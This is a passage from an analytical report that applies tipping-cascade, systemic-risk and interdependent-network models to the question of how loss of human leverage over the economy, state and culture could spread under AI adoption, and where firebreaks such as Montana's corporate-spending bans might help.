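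For a single system under steadily rising pressure, the forecasts were good shortly before the jump but much worse when made earlier or for a longer period. They also produced false alarms when the pressure rose close to the tipping point and then receded, because the method assumes that trends continue. A forecast for the economy could produce the same kind of false alarm if AI adoption slowed after a rapid start.

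Forecasts for the second system in a chain were worse. They kept some accuracy when the first system influenced the second in proportion to its own position, as in the equations above. But when the influence was strong only during the first system's jump, they were no better than guessing until that jump had begun, because the second system had shown no trend to extend. Ashwin and colleagues give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which sends the most meltwater into the Atlantic while it is melting and could disrupt the ocean's currents then. The wave of layoffs would be similar if most of its political effect came during the switch to AI.

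The negative result applies to chains in which a slow system drives a fast one. An example might be a legislature that slowly stops responding to its voters while the online media it regulates can change within months. Warnings about the media would then come only after the legislature had begun to tip.

Warning signs in one institution can also come from instability in another. Fang and colleagues report simulations in which variance and autocorrelation rose in the second system of a chain while it was still far from its own tipping point, because it was picking up fluctuations from the first. Conversely, in the example where the state tips at 0.55 while the economy is only at 0.26, someone watching only the economy would get no proper warning of the state's fall. Hastings and colleagues recommend monitoring the whole network for this reason.

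Early warning signals such as rising variance have performed poorly outside simulations. Fang and colleagues describe a test on 126 long data series for marine and freshwater species. For rising variance, 9 percent of the results were correct warnings, 53 percent were false alarms and 38 percent were missed changes. Data on institutions are often sparser. A country that votes every four years holds 15 national elections in 60 years, too few to measure a change in variance with any confidence. Monthly figures, such as the number of appeals against an agency's decisions, would be more useful if the agency kept counting them the same way after it introduced AI.

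### What the model assumes

Brummitt and colleagues describe their model as two steps removed from reality, because it simplifies field-specific models that are already simplifications. They offer it as a guide to what could happen. Applying it to human leverage adds several assumptions that nobody has tested.

The most important assumption is that institutions have two resting points. In the general form of the equation, the coefficient of the middle term sets how strongly a change feeds on itself. Brummitt and colleagues set it to 1 for simplicity. At 0.5, the tipping point falls from 0.385 to 0.136, and the hysteresis shrinks by the same proportion. At zero or below, the institution has only one resting point whatever the pressure, so it loses leverage gradually and regains it along the same path when the pressure falls. Loss could still spread from such an economy to such a state, but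 neither would change abruptly.

Kuran's theory of revolutions, which Brummitt and colleagues use as an example, gives some support for two resting points in politics. In this theory, people hide their opposition to a government until enough others have shown theirs, so public opposition can settle at a low or high level. The theory explains how people suddenly gain influence, but it doesn't show that AI would suddenly take that influence away.

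Ecologists have looked for tipping points for decades, and their evidence suggests caution. Hastings and colleagues cite a large analysis of field data in which small changes in conditions rarely produced a detectable jump, and gradual responses were more typical. They suggest that variety may be one reason, because individuals that tolerate different conditions don't all respond at the same point. The same could apply to a state made up of thousands of offices, where each might tip suddenly but at a different pressure, so the total would decline smoothly. A modeler should therefore run the chain both with and without jumps and report which conclusions depend on them.

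The links are also assumed to be linear, so doubling the loss in the economy always doubles the pressure it adds to the state. This makes the choice of zero point important. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019) gives a formula for how strong a link must be to tip a second system that is under no pressure of its own. The required strength is the second system's tipping point divided by how far the first system jumps.

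Whether a tipped economy also tips a state under no pressure of its own depends on σ and on the point from which the model measures the economy's influence. Brummitt and colleagues measure it from 0, so an intact economy protects the state, and σ must exceed 0.385/1.155, or about 0.33. The climate model that Fang and colleagues describe measures it from −1, so an intact system adds no pressure and gives no protection, and σ must exceed only 0.385/2.155, or about 0.18. If σ is 0.2, the state therefore tips in the second version but not in the first. The modeler has to decide which version is closer to the truth before assigning any pressures.

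A constant σ is doubtful as well, since automation may weaken the link from culture to the economy while the loss is under way.

Finally, x has a single value for each institution, so it has to measure only the influence of most people. The influence of owners and officials needs a separate equation.

### When influence runs both ways

A one-way chain leaves out closed loops, such as the one between company wealth and regulation. Adding a return link from the state to the economy changes the first equation to

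dx/dt = −x³ + x + a + σy

Brummitt and colleagues point out that the resting points then no longer have a general formula, but a computer can still find them. The table gives the results for a state under a pressure of 0.3, with σ = 0.2.

| | Link from economy to state only | Links in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at which the economy tips | 0.385 | 0.563 |
| Pressure at which it recovers, once both are lost | −0.385 | −0.618 |

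The return link from the state to the economy helps at first, because people who still control the state can use it to protect their place in the economy. The economy can therefore withstand almost 50% more pressure before it tips. But when it does tip, the state tips too, and losing the state makes control of the economy harder to regain. Because of these same links, recovery takes a much larger push in the other direction.

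With stronger links, a partial loss cannot last. If neither institution is under outside pressure and σ is above 0.5 in both directions, the model can settle only in a state where people keep leverage over both institutions or lose it over both.

*Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (2019) reports that, when two systems influence each other, a cascade is more likely if one of the two links is negative. A negative link is meant to represent resistance, but because the link is linear, its effect reverses when x changes sign. If a lost economy strengthens people's hold on the state, an intact economy must weaken it. With σ at −0.2 and the economy intact at x = −1, the state's tipping point is 0.185, compared with 0.385 without a link. The state may then tip first and tip the economy through the positive link.

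A modeler should not assume by accident that secure workers neglect politics, though perhaps they do. A better equation for resistance would switch on the negative link only after people had lost something, and would add a delay while they notice and organize.

If the two links have opposite signs and are strong enough (above about 0.35 when there is no outside pressure), the institutions never settle. People lose control of the economy, organize to regain control of the state, and use it to restore their position in the economy. Then they stop organizing and lose control of the state again, and the cycle repeats. So a temporary recovery of human leverage would not prove that the danger had passed.

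When three institutions all influence one another, calculating the results by hand is impractical, and the results depend on many numbers that nobody has measured. Climate scientists face a similar problem. Fang and colleagues describe a model of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic current system and the Amazon rainforest, each with its own tipping point, speed and links to the others. Because these properties are uncertain, the researchers ran the model many times with different combinations of values. Links between the systems tended to make the whole less stable, and the ice sheets often started the cascades.

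A modeler of institutions could do the same and report how often a loss in the economy reached the state or culture, and which links made the most difference. Fang and colleagues warn that most such climate models rely heavily on expert judgment for their tipping points and link strengths, even though the physical processes can be measured. For institutions, those judgments would have even less data behind them, so the percentages would not be forecasts. The model would be more useful for identifying which judgments affect the results enough to be worth replacing with measurements.

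## Computing systemic-risk measures for institutions

The tipping-point models show how a loss of leverage could spread, but they don't give a simple score for how much damage each institution could do to the others. Engineers have computed such scores for infrastructure since 2001, and finance researchers developed many more after the banking crisis of 2008. The formulas are easy to reuse, but the data on human leverage they would need is much harder to find.

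### Adding up losses with a coupling matrix

*Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (Haimes and Jiang, 2001) adapts a method that economists use to trace how a fall in one industry's sales affects other industries. Its inoperability model measures the share of its function that each infrastructure, such as electricity or water, has lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The model calculates these losses after a disruption has spread, using the initial disruption and a table of how strongly each infrastructure depends on the others.

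The same arithmetic works for human leverage if 1 means that people have lost all their leverage over an institution. The table below is a coupling matrix with invented entries. Each entry is how much leverage people lose over the row institution for every unit they lose over the column institution.

| | Loss in the economy | Loss in the state | Loss in culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the economy** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
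| **Effect on the state** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Effect on culture** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

Suppose AI directly removes a tenth of people's leverage over the economy, an initial loss of 0.10. In the first round, this causes a loss of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 in the state and 0.04 in culture. In the second round, these losses cause a further loss of 0.023 in the economy, and the losses in the state and culture also increase each other. The new losses total 0.090 in the first round, 0.054 in the second, 0.039 in the third and 0.026 in the fourth, and they keep shrinking.

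A modeler can find the final result without following every round. Let s be the list of initial losses, W the matrix and h the list of final losses. Each institution's final loss is its initial loss plus whatever the others pass on to it:

h = s + Wh

The solution is h = (I − W)⁻¹s, where I is the identity matrix. It gives final losses of 0.154 in the economy, 0.115 in the state and 0.096 in culture, a total of 0.365. Almost three quarters of this total comes from spread.

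If the initial loss of 0.10 is in the state instead, the total is 0.297, and if it is in culture, 0.292. A loss that starts in the economy therefore does the most damage to the system in this example, while the state is the most vulnerable to losses that start elsewhere. These totals count a loss in each institution equally. A modeler who thinks that losing the state matters more would have to give it a larger weight, and no data can settle what that weight should be.

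For infrastructure, the entries can come from records of what industries buy from one another. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) reports Dietzenbacher and Miller's argument that inoperability is just lost output divided by normal output, so the model adds little to ordinary economic analysis. Their argument also shows how much the model relies on those records. Nobody keeps a similar record of how far a court's responsiveness to the public depends on newspapers. The entries for human leverage would have to come from experiments or judgment, and even the link measured in the Kananga tax campaign could be 0.43 or 0.06, depending on the comparison.

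### Passing on each loss only once

*DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) introduced a score for how much of a financial system's value one bank's troubles could affect. Its inputs are the loans between banks, each bank's equity (what it owns minus what it owes) and each bank's economic weight. The link from a borrower to a lender is the loan divided by the lender's equity, capped at 1. If a bank with $20 million in equity has lent another bank $10 million, the link is 0.5, so the lender loses half its equity if the borrower fails and a tenth if the borrower loses a fifth of its equity.

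The score is the share of the system's total value that the distress reaches. *DebtRank-transparency* (Thurner and Poledna, 2013) subtracts the initial loss, so its score covers only the distress that has spread.

Under the original rule, a bank passes on losses only once, right after it first receives a loss. For the invented matrix, this rule gives losses of 0.123 in the economy, 0.066 in the state and 0.055 in culture, a total of 0.244 instead of 0.365.

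The gap arises in the second round. By then, the economy has passed on its initial 0.10, and the state and culture have passed on the 0.05 and 0.04 they received from it. The second round brings new losses of 0.023 in the economy, 0.016 in the state and 0.015 in culture. Under the original rule, these losses spread no further, because each institution passes on losses only once. In the full calculation, they cause another 0.121 of losses in later rounds, which is the whole difference between the two totals.

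Battiston and his co-authors left out the later rounds because they saw no simple economic meaning in a loss that travels around a loop forever. Three years later, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) restored those rounds in *DebtRank*, deriving them from ordinary bank accounting. They showed that the original score is a lower bound, which can be far too low. The two versions agree if a loss can reach each bank by only one route. The version with repeated rounds gave losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large for 183 European banks and 1.5 times as large in the invented example.

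The full calculation seems the better default for institutions, because a second loss usually has further effects. If layoffs weaken a union and a hostile law then weakens it again, its members lose political influence both times. But the modeler has to check that the initial loss doesn't already include the returning one. If the initial 0.10 includes the effect of weaker labor law, counting that law again when the loss comes back from the state would overstate the total.

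The name "DebtRank" can also mislead, because *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) uses it for the version with repeated rounds. Anyone who reports a DebtRank should say which rule they used to compute it.

Battiston and colleagues applied their score to 22 institutions that received most of the US Federal Reserve's $1.2 trillion in emergency loans during the financial crisis. Early in the crisis, the average institution could affect 8 percent of the network's value. At the peak, the average was 52 percent. Many institutions could then each affect more than 70 percent despite holding less than a tenth of the total assets, so size was a poor guide to importance.

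The loans between the banks were recorded in the banks' own books but were confidential, so the researchers used the banks' shareholdings in one another as a substitute for the real network. They advise caution about these figures for that reason.

### What the spectral radius means

In the invented example, each round of losses is eventually about 0.68 times as large as the one before. This factor is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Bardoscia and colleagues show that if the radius is below 1, the rounds of losses die out. If it is above 1, the losses grow until at least one bank fails, whatever the size of the initial shock.

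The next table shows how the solution of h = s + Wh changes when every entry in W rises by the same percentage. The initial loss is still 0.10 in the economy.

| Increase in every entry | Spectral radius | Economy | State | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 1.02 | −1.44 | −2.19 | −1.85 |

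The losses rise slowly at first and then very fast. At 40 percent, the spectral radius is still below 1, but people lose slightly more than all their leverage over the state, which is impossible. At 50 percent, the sum of the rounds no longer converges. A computer can still solve the equations, but the losses it returns are negative and meaningless. A modeler should therefore check the spectral radius before trusting the solution.

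People can keep some of their leverage even when the radius is 1.02. Suppose the modeler computes the losses round by round and caps each institution's loss at 1. With entries 50 percent higher, people lose the last of their leverage over the state in round 17. The state then has no further loss to pass on, and the remaining links, between the economy and culture, have a radius of only 0.42, so later losses shrink toward zero. People keep about 16 percent of their leverage over the economy and 5 percent over culture. Bardoscia and colleagues describe the same effect in banking, where the failure of some banks can leave a smaller system that is stable.

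The spectral radius also contains no information about time. If one round took four years, the state would hold out for almost 70 years, and the matrix entries would probably change long before then. With an initial loss of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the state would hold out for nearly 80 rounds.

In the linear model, even a tiny loss eventually destroys an institution if the radius is above 1, which is implausible. Small losses may pass on weakly and large ones strongly. A newspaper, for example, may survive losing one advertiser but not ten. *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2016) handles this by computing two radii, one for links at full strength and one for their strength when losses are very small. The system is stable if the full-strength radius is below 1 and unstable if the small-loss radius is above 1. If 1 lies between the two,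 the system could be either. Suppose every entry in the invented matrix is 50 percent higher, and small losses pass on at only half that strength. The radii are then 1.02 and 0.51, so the matrix alone can't show whether losses would grow.

Losses can grow large even when the radius is low, because the radius measures only how losses grow by going around loops. A one-way chain has no loops, so its radius is zero however strong the links are. If every link in such a chain tripled the loss, an initial loss of 0.10 would become 0.30 in the second institution and 0.90 in the third.

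Loops that each shrink a loss can together amplify it. With entries 50 percent higher, a loss that goes from the economy to the state and back returns at about a third of its original size, and every other loop in the example is weaker still. The spectral radius is nevertheless above 1, because each institution belongs to several loops and their effects combine.

The 2016 study found the same problem in a simulation based on the balance sheets of the 50 largest European banks. The simulation started from a network without loops and added loans between more and more pairs of banks, while keeping each bank's total lending and borrowing fixed. Instability could appear when only 3 percent of the possible loans existed, even though no bank's own accounts showed that it had taken on more risk. A network of institutions could become unstable in a similar way if each came to rely a little on many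 others, even if no institution's total reliance on the others increased.

### When losses don't grow

The amplification in DebtRank depends on how lenders account for bad loans. In 2001, Eisenberg and Noe published a model in which losses can spread from bank to bank but never grow. Its inputs are the money each bank has from outside the network and a complete list of who owes what to whom. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) gives the central formula:

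pᵢ = min{eᵢ + Σⱼ Πⱼᵢpⱼ, p̄ᵢ}

Here pᵢ is what bank i pays, p̄ᵢ is what it owes, eᵢ is its outside money, and Πⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's payments that goes to bank i. Each bank pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise pays out everything it has. To find the payments, the modeler starts by assuming that every bank pays in full, then finds the ones that can't, lowers their payments, and checks again until no more banks fail. The output is what each bank pays and which banks fail.

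An invented example shows the difference from DebtRank. Bank B has lent $10 million to bank A, and bank C has lent $12 million to bank B. A and B each have equity of $2 million, and C has $20 million. A then loses $5 million on a property deal:

- **Clearing the debts:** A can pay B only $7 million. B has another $4 million of its own, so it pays C $11 million. A and B have each lost their $2 million of equity and C has lost $1 million. The total is $5 million, the same as the original loss.
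- **The DebtRank rule:** A has failed, so B writes off the whole $10 million loan and fails too. C then writes off its $12 million loan to B. The three banks have now lost $16 million of equity.

Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico (2016), in *Rethinking Financial Contagion*, call the first result loss conservation. They point out that the Eisenberg–Noe model rules out amplification by assumption, whatever the data. Banks probably fall somewhere in between, since creditors usually recover something from a failed bank, but not at once. Lenders also lose money on borrowers that survive. Bardoscia and colleagues cite an estimate that two thirds of the losses from troubled borrowers came from lowering the value of loans and a third from actual defaults.

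Human leverage, by contrast, has no fixed total, though a modeler could set one at 100 points for convenience. When the caseworkers at the disability agency lost influence, the minister gained some, but some may have gone to nobody. People can also create leverage, as voters did when they organized against data centers.

*Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (2025) presents a variant closer to the concern about people, in which banks also owe money to society and systemic risk is measured by how much society receives. A similar measure could score institutions on what they still deliver to the public. But this would measure people's welfare and could miss a complete loss of leverage, because people can receive generous payments from a state they no longer influence.

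### Scores based on market prices

CoVaR, which Adrian and Brunnermeier developed, avoids the need for a list of debts by using stock prices. It builds on value at risk, the loss that a firm or market exceeds in only 5 percent of weeks. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when one particular firm is in distress. The usual score, ΔCoVaR, is how much higher this is than when the firm is having a typical week:

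ΔCoVaR = β × (the firm's value at risk − its median loss)

The coefficient β comes from a regression on the system's worst weeks and measures how much worse they get as the firm's losses rise. If a hypothetical bank's value at risk is a 12 percent loss, its median loss is zero and β is 0.3, then its ΔCoVaR is 3.6 percentage points. Researchers can compute ΔCoVaR for thousands of firms because it needs only a history of stock returns.

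A high ΔCoVaR doesn't show that a firm's troubles cause those of the system. In *Systemic Risk Measures*, Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2025) call it "a tall order" to tell contagion from risks that firms share, and they note that such measures often bypass the question. This is a serious drawback for a model of institutions, because if AI put pressure on courts and newspapers in the same years, a CoVaR for courts would be high even if the two had no effect on each other.

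SRISK is an estimate of how much capital a bank would lack if the stock market fell by 40 percent over six months. Its inputs are the bank's market value, its debts, the share of its market value it would probably lose in such a crash, and the minimum capital it needs, which Acharya and colleagues set at 8 percent of its assets:

SRISK = 0.08 × (debts + V) − V

V is the bank's market value after the crash. Suppose a bank has a market value of $10 billion, owes $90 billion and would lose half its market value in the crash. V is then $5 billion, and the bank needs 8 percent of $95 billion, or $7.6 billion, so it would be $2.6 billion short.

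Share prices can't stand in for human leverage. Parliaments and courts have no shares, and a company's share price reflects what its owners expect to earn. If a company replaces its staff with cheaper AI, its share price may rise as its workers lose leverage.

A modeler could look for another series, such as the monthly share of appeals that citizens win against an agency, but would struggle to get enough data. Acharya and colleagues use ten years of mostly weekly returns, which gives about 520 observations for each firm, and only 26 of these fall in the worst 5 percent. A yearly index of human leverage would take 520 years to supply as many observations.

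### How well the scores have predicted bank failures

Acharya and colleagues tested these measures on 1,131 US banks from 1959 to 2023, 51 of which failed or needed government assistance, including Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank in 2023. The researchers report each measure's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a bank about to fail has a worse score than a bank that isn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect measure would have an AUC of 1.

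| Measure | AUC for failure within a year |
|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | 0.564 |
| Expected loss when the market falls (MES) | 0.650 |
| Four-variable balance-sheet model | 0.846 |
| Assets divided by market value of equity | 0.880 |
| SRISK divided by market value | 0.910 |

SRISK performed best, and ΔCoVaR was barely better than chance. The team included Brunnermeier, who helped invent CoVaR, and Acharya, who helped invent SRISK, so CoVaR's low score did not come from a hostile review. When the researchers also accounted for bond-market stress, ΔCoVaR's AUC rose to 0.658.

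Most of SRISK's success comes from leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, which measures how thin a bank's cushion against losses is. Leverage alone scores 0.880, without any estimate of how the bank would fare in a crash.

Even a score with an AUC of 0.91 produces many false alarms, because failures are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 banks will fail next year. The score might catch four of them if the regulator accepts false alarms for 15 percent of the healthy banks. The score would then flag 153 banks, 149 of which would survive the year.

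The ranking also changes with the time horizon. The balance-sheet model predicted failures within three or five years better than any market measure, with AUCs of 0.810 and 0.771. Combining it with market data gave the best results at every horizon. Gradual disempowerment might take decades, so facts that change slowly, such as whether an agency still has staff who could take over from its software, may be more useful than signals that change every week.

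Predicting which banks will suffer is easier than predicting when a crisis will come. Acharya and colleagues designed their tests of market losses to compare firms within a period of stress, and note that risk measures tend to be low just before the stress begins. *Back to the future* (Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues, 2020) studied eight panics from before the United States had federal deposit insurance. It found that CoVaR and SRISK helped identify the most important New York banks up to six months before a panic, but were "only somewhat effective" at predicting the panics themselves. Similar scores for institutions might therefore show which ones are fragile, but not when a crisis will come.

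### What human leverage lacks

The table compares the data each measure needs with the closest substitute for human leverage.

| Measure | Data it needs | Closest substitute | Could it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoperability model | Records of purchases between industries | Measured or estimated coupling strengths | Yes, for exploring assumptions |
| DebtRank | Loans, equity and economic weights | Coupling strengths and a judgment of how much each institution matters | Yes, as a lower estimate |
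| Eisenberg–Noe clearing | A full list of debts | None | No |
| CoVaR | Years of frequent market prices | Monthly records, such as successful appeals | Not with present data |
| SRISK | Market values, debts and a required minimum | An estimate of how much leverage people hold in reserve | Only the idea of a reserve |

CoVaR and SRISK require a price, and human leverage has none because nobody trades it. Clearing models require a ledger and a conservation law, which human leverage also lacks. DebtRank normally uses a ledger too, but its rule for passing on losses works with any matrix, including one that experts have filled in by judgment.

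Modelers can't apply SRISK's formula to human control without an agreed minimum of human leverage to replace its 8 percent capital requirement. They can still measure how much leverage people have in reserve as well as how much they lose. Two agencies may lose the same number of caseworkers, but people have more leverage in reserve at an agency that has kept its old procedures and can rehire quickly.

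The coupling matrix and its spectral radius are the easiest measures to transfer because they require only the matrix's entries. Even for banks, these entries are only partly known, so *Spectral signatures of structural change in financial networks* (2024) estimates the radius using random networks that match the available information about the real one. Regulators at least know how much each bank lends and borrows in total, but there are no equivalent totals for human leverage.

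The spectral radius can't serve as a forecast when the matrix entries are based on judgment. If all the entries in the invented matrix could be up to 50 percent too high or too low, the radius could be anywhere from 0.34 to 1.02. It is more useful to calculate how wrong the entries would have to be to change the conclusion. The radius would reach 1 if all of them were about 47 percent higher. If only the effect of the economy on the state were wrong, it would have to be about 2.1 instead of 0.5 to bring the radius to 1. A bias shared by all the estimates is therefore more dangerous here than one bad estimate, and it could easily arise if the same few experts supplied every number.

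## Choosing where to place firebreaks

A modeler can also use a coupling matrix to compare remedies, even if its entries are only judgments. Many remedies are firebreaks, which keep loss of control in one institution from reaching another. Different kinds of firebreak change different parts of a model, and the same firebreak can help one society and harm another.

### Five kinds of firebreak

Weakening a link is the simplest kind of firebreak to model. For example, a cap on company donations to politicians would lower the matrix entry for the economy's effect on the state. A government can also make some of its offices independent of outside support. Ring-fencing does something similar in banking by keeping ordinary deposits and riskier trading in legally separate companies.

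A reserve is spare capacity that absorbs a loss before it does damage, such as caseworkers who can still decide claims without the software. A delay slows a loss, as when a law makes an agency run its old procedures alongside a new AI system for two years. Using different suppliers keeps a fault in one company's AI model from affecting every institution at once.

The table applies each kind to the invented matrix from the previous section. In this example, AI directly removes a tenth of people's leverage over the economy. The total is the sum of the final losses in the economy, the state and culture.

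| Firebreak | What changes in the model | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.365 |
| Weaker link from economy to state | One entry falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.267 |
| Half of the state's offices independent | Both entries in the state's row fall by half | 0.234 |
| Reserve in the state | The state absorbs the first 0.05 of loss that reaches it | 0.217 |
| Delay | Each round takes longer | 0.365 |
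| Different suppliers | The initial losses, if they come from a shared supplier | 0.365 |

The reserve has the lowest total here, but its advantage depends on the size of the loss, because a reserve absorbs a fixed amount while a weaker link removes a fixed share of whatever passes through it. In this example, the weaker link leaves the lower total once the initial loss exceeds about 0.15. At an initial loss of 0.20, it leaves 0.533, compared with 0.582 for the reserve. The comparison ignores cost, and nobody knows whether keeping the reserve would cost less than halving the link.

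Delay alone doesn't change the final losses, because the equation for them doesn't include time. It helps only if people use the time to repair something or if the pressure is temporary. In the tipping-point model, for example, a slow-changing state survived a ten-year switch to AI.

Using different suppliers doesn't change the results in the table because the loss starts in one institution. If one supplier's faulty update removed 0.10 of people's leverage over all three institutions, the total would be 0.955. It would fall to 0.657 if the state had bought its AI from another supplier and didn't receive the update.

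### Where the loss starts

The best link to weaken depends on which institution loses leverage first. Each row of the next table shows the result of halving one link. The last column gives the total if a common cause removes 0.10 from all three institutions.

| Link halved | Loss starts in the economy | Loss starts in the state | Loss starts in culture | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.365 | 0.297 | 0.292 | 0.955 |
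| Economy → state | **0.267** | 0.257 | 0.256 | **0.779** |
| Economy → culture | 0.285 | 0.264 | 0.263 | 0.811 |
| State → economy | 0.311 | **0.222** | 0.251 | 0.785 |
| State → culture | 0.321 | 0.235 | 0.258 | 0.814 |
| Culture → economy | 0.333 | 0.273 | 0.242 | 0.848 |
| Culture → state | 0.316 | 0.259 | **0.215** | 0.790 |

In each of the first three columns, the best firebreak is on a link leading out of the institution where the loss began, so the dispute over where the spiral starts affects where to place one. Someone who expects the loss to start in the economy would halve the link from the economy to the state and give little priority to the link from culture to the state. Someone who accepts the culture-first account in *Memetic Capture* would do the opposite.

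If a common cause hits all three institutions, the three best choices give almost equal totals: 0.779, 0.785 and 0.790. Halving the common pressure would help much more, reducing the total to 0.477.

### Which offices to make independent first

Network models can show which offices should become independent, which the matrix can't do because it treats the state as a single unit. In *Towards designing robust coupled networks* (2011), Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues studied pairs of random networks with an average of four links per node. When they chose nodes at random, they had to make about 40 percent of them independent of the other network before the collapse became gradual rather than abrupt, compared with about 10 percent when they chose the nodes with the most links.

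The choice of independent nodes also affected how much damage the two networks could withstand. With 10 percent of the nodes independent, the networks collapsed after about 45 percent of the nodes in one network had failed if the independent nodes were chosen at random, and after about 65 percent if they were the best-connected nodes in each network. A single network on its own collapses after 75 percent of its nodes fail.

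These results assume that someone can design both networks from scratch. In an existing system, it may be more practical to pick pairs of nodes that already depend on each other and free both from that dependence. But a hub in one network often has an unimportant partner in the other, so the modeler has to decide which network's hubs to favor. Schneider and colleagues found that favoring hubs in the network that was hit first worked barely better than choosing at random, while favoring hubs in the other network helped a lot.

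The first failures are random, and a hub's independence does not protect it from them. Each one also makes a partner in the second network fail. If that partner is a hub, its failure cuts off many of its neighbors, and their partners in the first network then fail too. If AI replaces people in companies first, the model therefore implies that it is better to make the most central public offices independent of companies than to make the most central companies independent of public offices.

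The number of links isn't always the best guide to a node's importance. Schneider and colleagues also ranked nodes by betweenness, which is how many of the shortest routes between other nodes pass through them. In networks made of several tight groups with few connections between them, ranking by betweenness identified the bridges and gave better results than counting links. For example, an ombudsman with a small staff may have few contacts but be the only route by which claimants' complaints reach parliament.

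The researchers also tested their method on a map of Italy's power grid and communication network, with 310 power stations and 39 servers. Making the four servers with the highest betweenness independent clearly reduced the damage when 14 random servers failed. This result comes from a simulation that paired each server with the geographically nearest power station. Engineers dispute how much such dependence between the networks contributed to Italy's 2003 blackout.

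Other studies of hubs seem to reach a different conclusion. *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack* (2010) concludes that protecting well-connected nodes, which works in single networks, does little for interdependent ones. But protection in that study only makes a hub less likely to fail at the start. The hub can still fail later because its partner fails, which independence would prevent.

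*Correlated network of networks enhances robustness against catastrophic failures* (Min and Zheng, 2017) is harder to reconcile with the advice of Schneider and colleagues. Min and Zheng found that the risk of sudden collapse can disappear if hubs carry most of the connections between networks and connect mainly to other hubs. Schneider and colleagues would cut those connections first. The two teams use different rules for when a node works, so a modeler has to find out how real offices depend on one another before following either. The layout matters too. In *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, making only some nodes independent did not prevent a sudden collapse on square grids.

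### Reserves and extra suppliers

A reserve can also help the offices around it. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes*, gave some nodes a backup that keeps them and the nodes connected to them working after they lose touch with the main cluster. For two fully dependent random networks, the collapse stops being abrupt once more than 17.56 percent of the nodes have a backup, however many links the nodes have. The general formula for n such networks is

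ρ = 1 − e^(1−1/n)/n

The share of nodes that need a backup, ρ, is about 35 percent for three networks, roughly double the share for two. In one pair of networks with large hubs, 8.6 percent was enough.

A collapse that is mathematically continuous can still be steep. If the same share of nodes fails at random in each of two random networks with four links per node, Yuan and colleagues' equations imply that, without backups, nothing works once 22 percent have failed. With backups at 17.56 percent of the nodes, about 37 percent of all nodes still work after 25 percent have failed, but only 7 percent do after 30 percent have failed. Backups let the networks withstand more failures, but an official who relied on a slow decline would be caught unprepared.

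Having several suppliers works in a different way. Shao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations*, let each node depend on several nodes in the other network and keep working as long as one of them did. Their equation for the share of network A that survives is

μ_A = R(1 − e^(−cμ_B))(1 − e^(−aμ_A))

R is the share of A left after the initial failures, μ_B is the share of network B that survives, c is the average number of supporters per node in A, and a is the average number of links per node within A. A matching equation describes B. With four links per node and initial failures only in A, the equations imply that A can lose up to 57 percent of its nodes before collapsing if each node has four supporters on average, and 71 percent if each has ten on average. If each node has exactly one partner, the limit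 is 39 percent. As the number of supporters grows, each network behaves more like a network on its own.

This works only if any one supporter is enough. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (Banerjee, Das and Sen, 2017) argues that a realistic model must include both dependence on any one of several things and dependence on all of them. Suppose an office has four AI suppliers, and each fails independently 10 percent of the time. If any one can do the whole job, the office almost never stops. If each handles a different step, all four work at once only 66 percent of the time, so the office is more fragile than it would be with one supplier doing everything. If the suppliers' models tend to fail together, having several that can each do the whole job offers less protection than the first calculation suggests.

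### Montana's century-long firebreak

Montana had a firebreak between companies and elections for a hundred years. In 1912, its voters banned corporations from spending money to influence elections, as *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes. The measure won 76 percent of the vote because people were angry about the political power of the mining company Amalgamated Copper. Some years earlier, the state's mining magnates had bribed legislators.

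The ban lasted until 2012, when the US Supreme Court struck it down. The court had ruled two years earlier, in *Citizens United*, that corporations have a constitutional right to spend money on elections. Montana's experience shows that a firebreak can survive for generations, but we can't tell how much company influence the ban blocked because we can't observe what would have happened without it. A model that included only Montana's companies, legislature and voters would have left out the Supreme Court, the institution that removed the firebreak.

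In November 2026 Montanans tried again with Initiative 194, which takes away the power of corporations, trade associations and nonprofits to spend money for or against candidates and ballot initiatives. *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (Mabie, 2026) reports that it passed by 65 percent to 34. It will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court stops it. Opponents sued on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. Hawaii passed a similar law, Act 11, in May 2026, and it also faces lawsuits.

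The new law rests on the idea that a state creates corporations and can decide which powers to give them. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, who devised this theory, told Osmonbekov that no court has ever required a state to give corporations the power to spend on politics. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, replied that a state can't make companies give up constitutional rights in order to incorporate. He expects the law to fail.

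Even if the law survives, it won't block all political money, because it exempts individuals and political action committees. Moore concedes that it won't stop Elon Musk from writing a large check, and expects it mainly to stop donors from hiding behind organizations that don't name them. In the invented matrix, suppose that a ban would halve the link from the economy to the state, but half of the blocked influence returns through wealthy owners. The link then falls only to 0.375, and the total loss is 0.312. Without the returning influence, the loss would be 0.267, so the ban loses almost half of its benefit.

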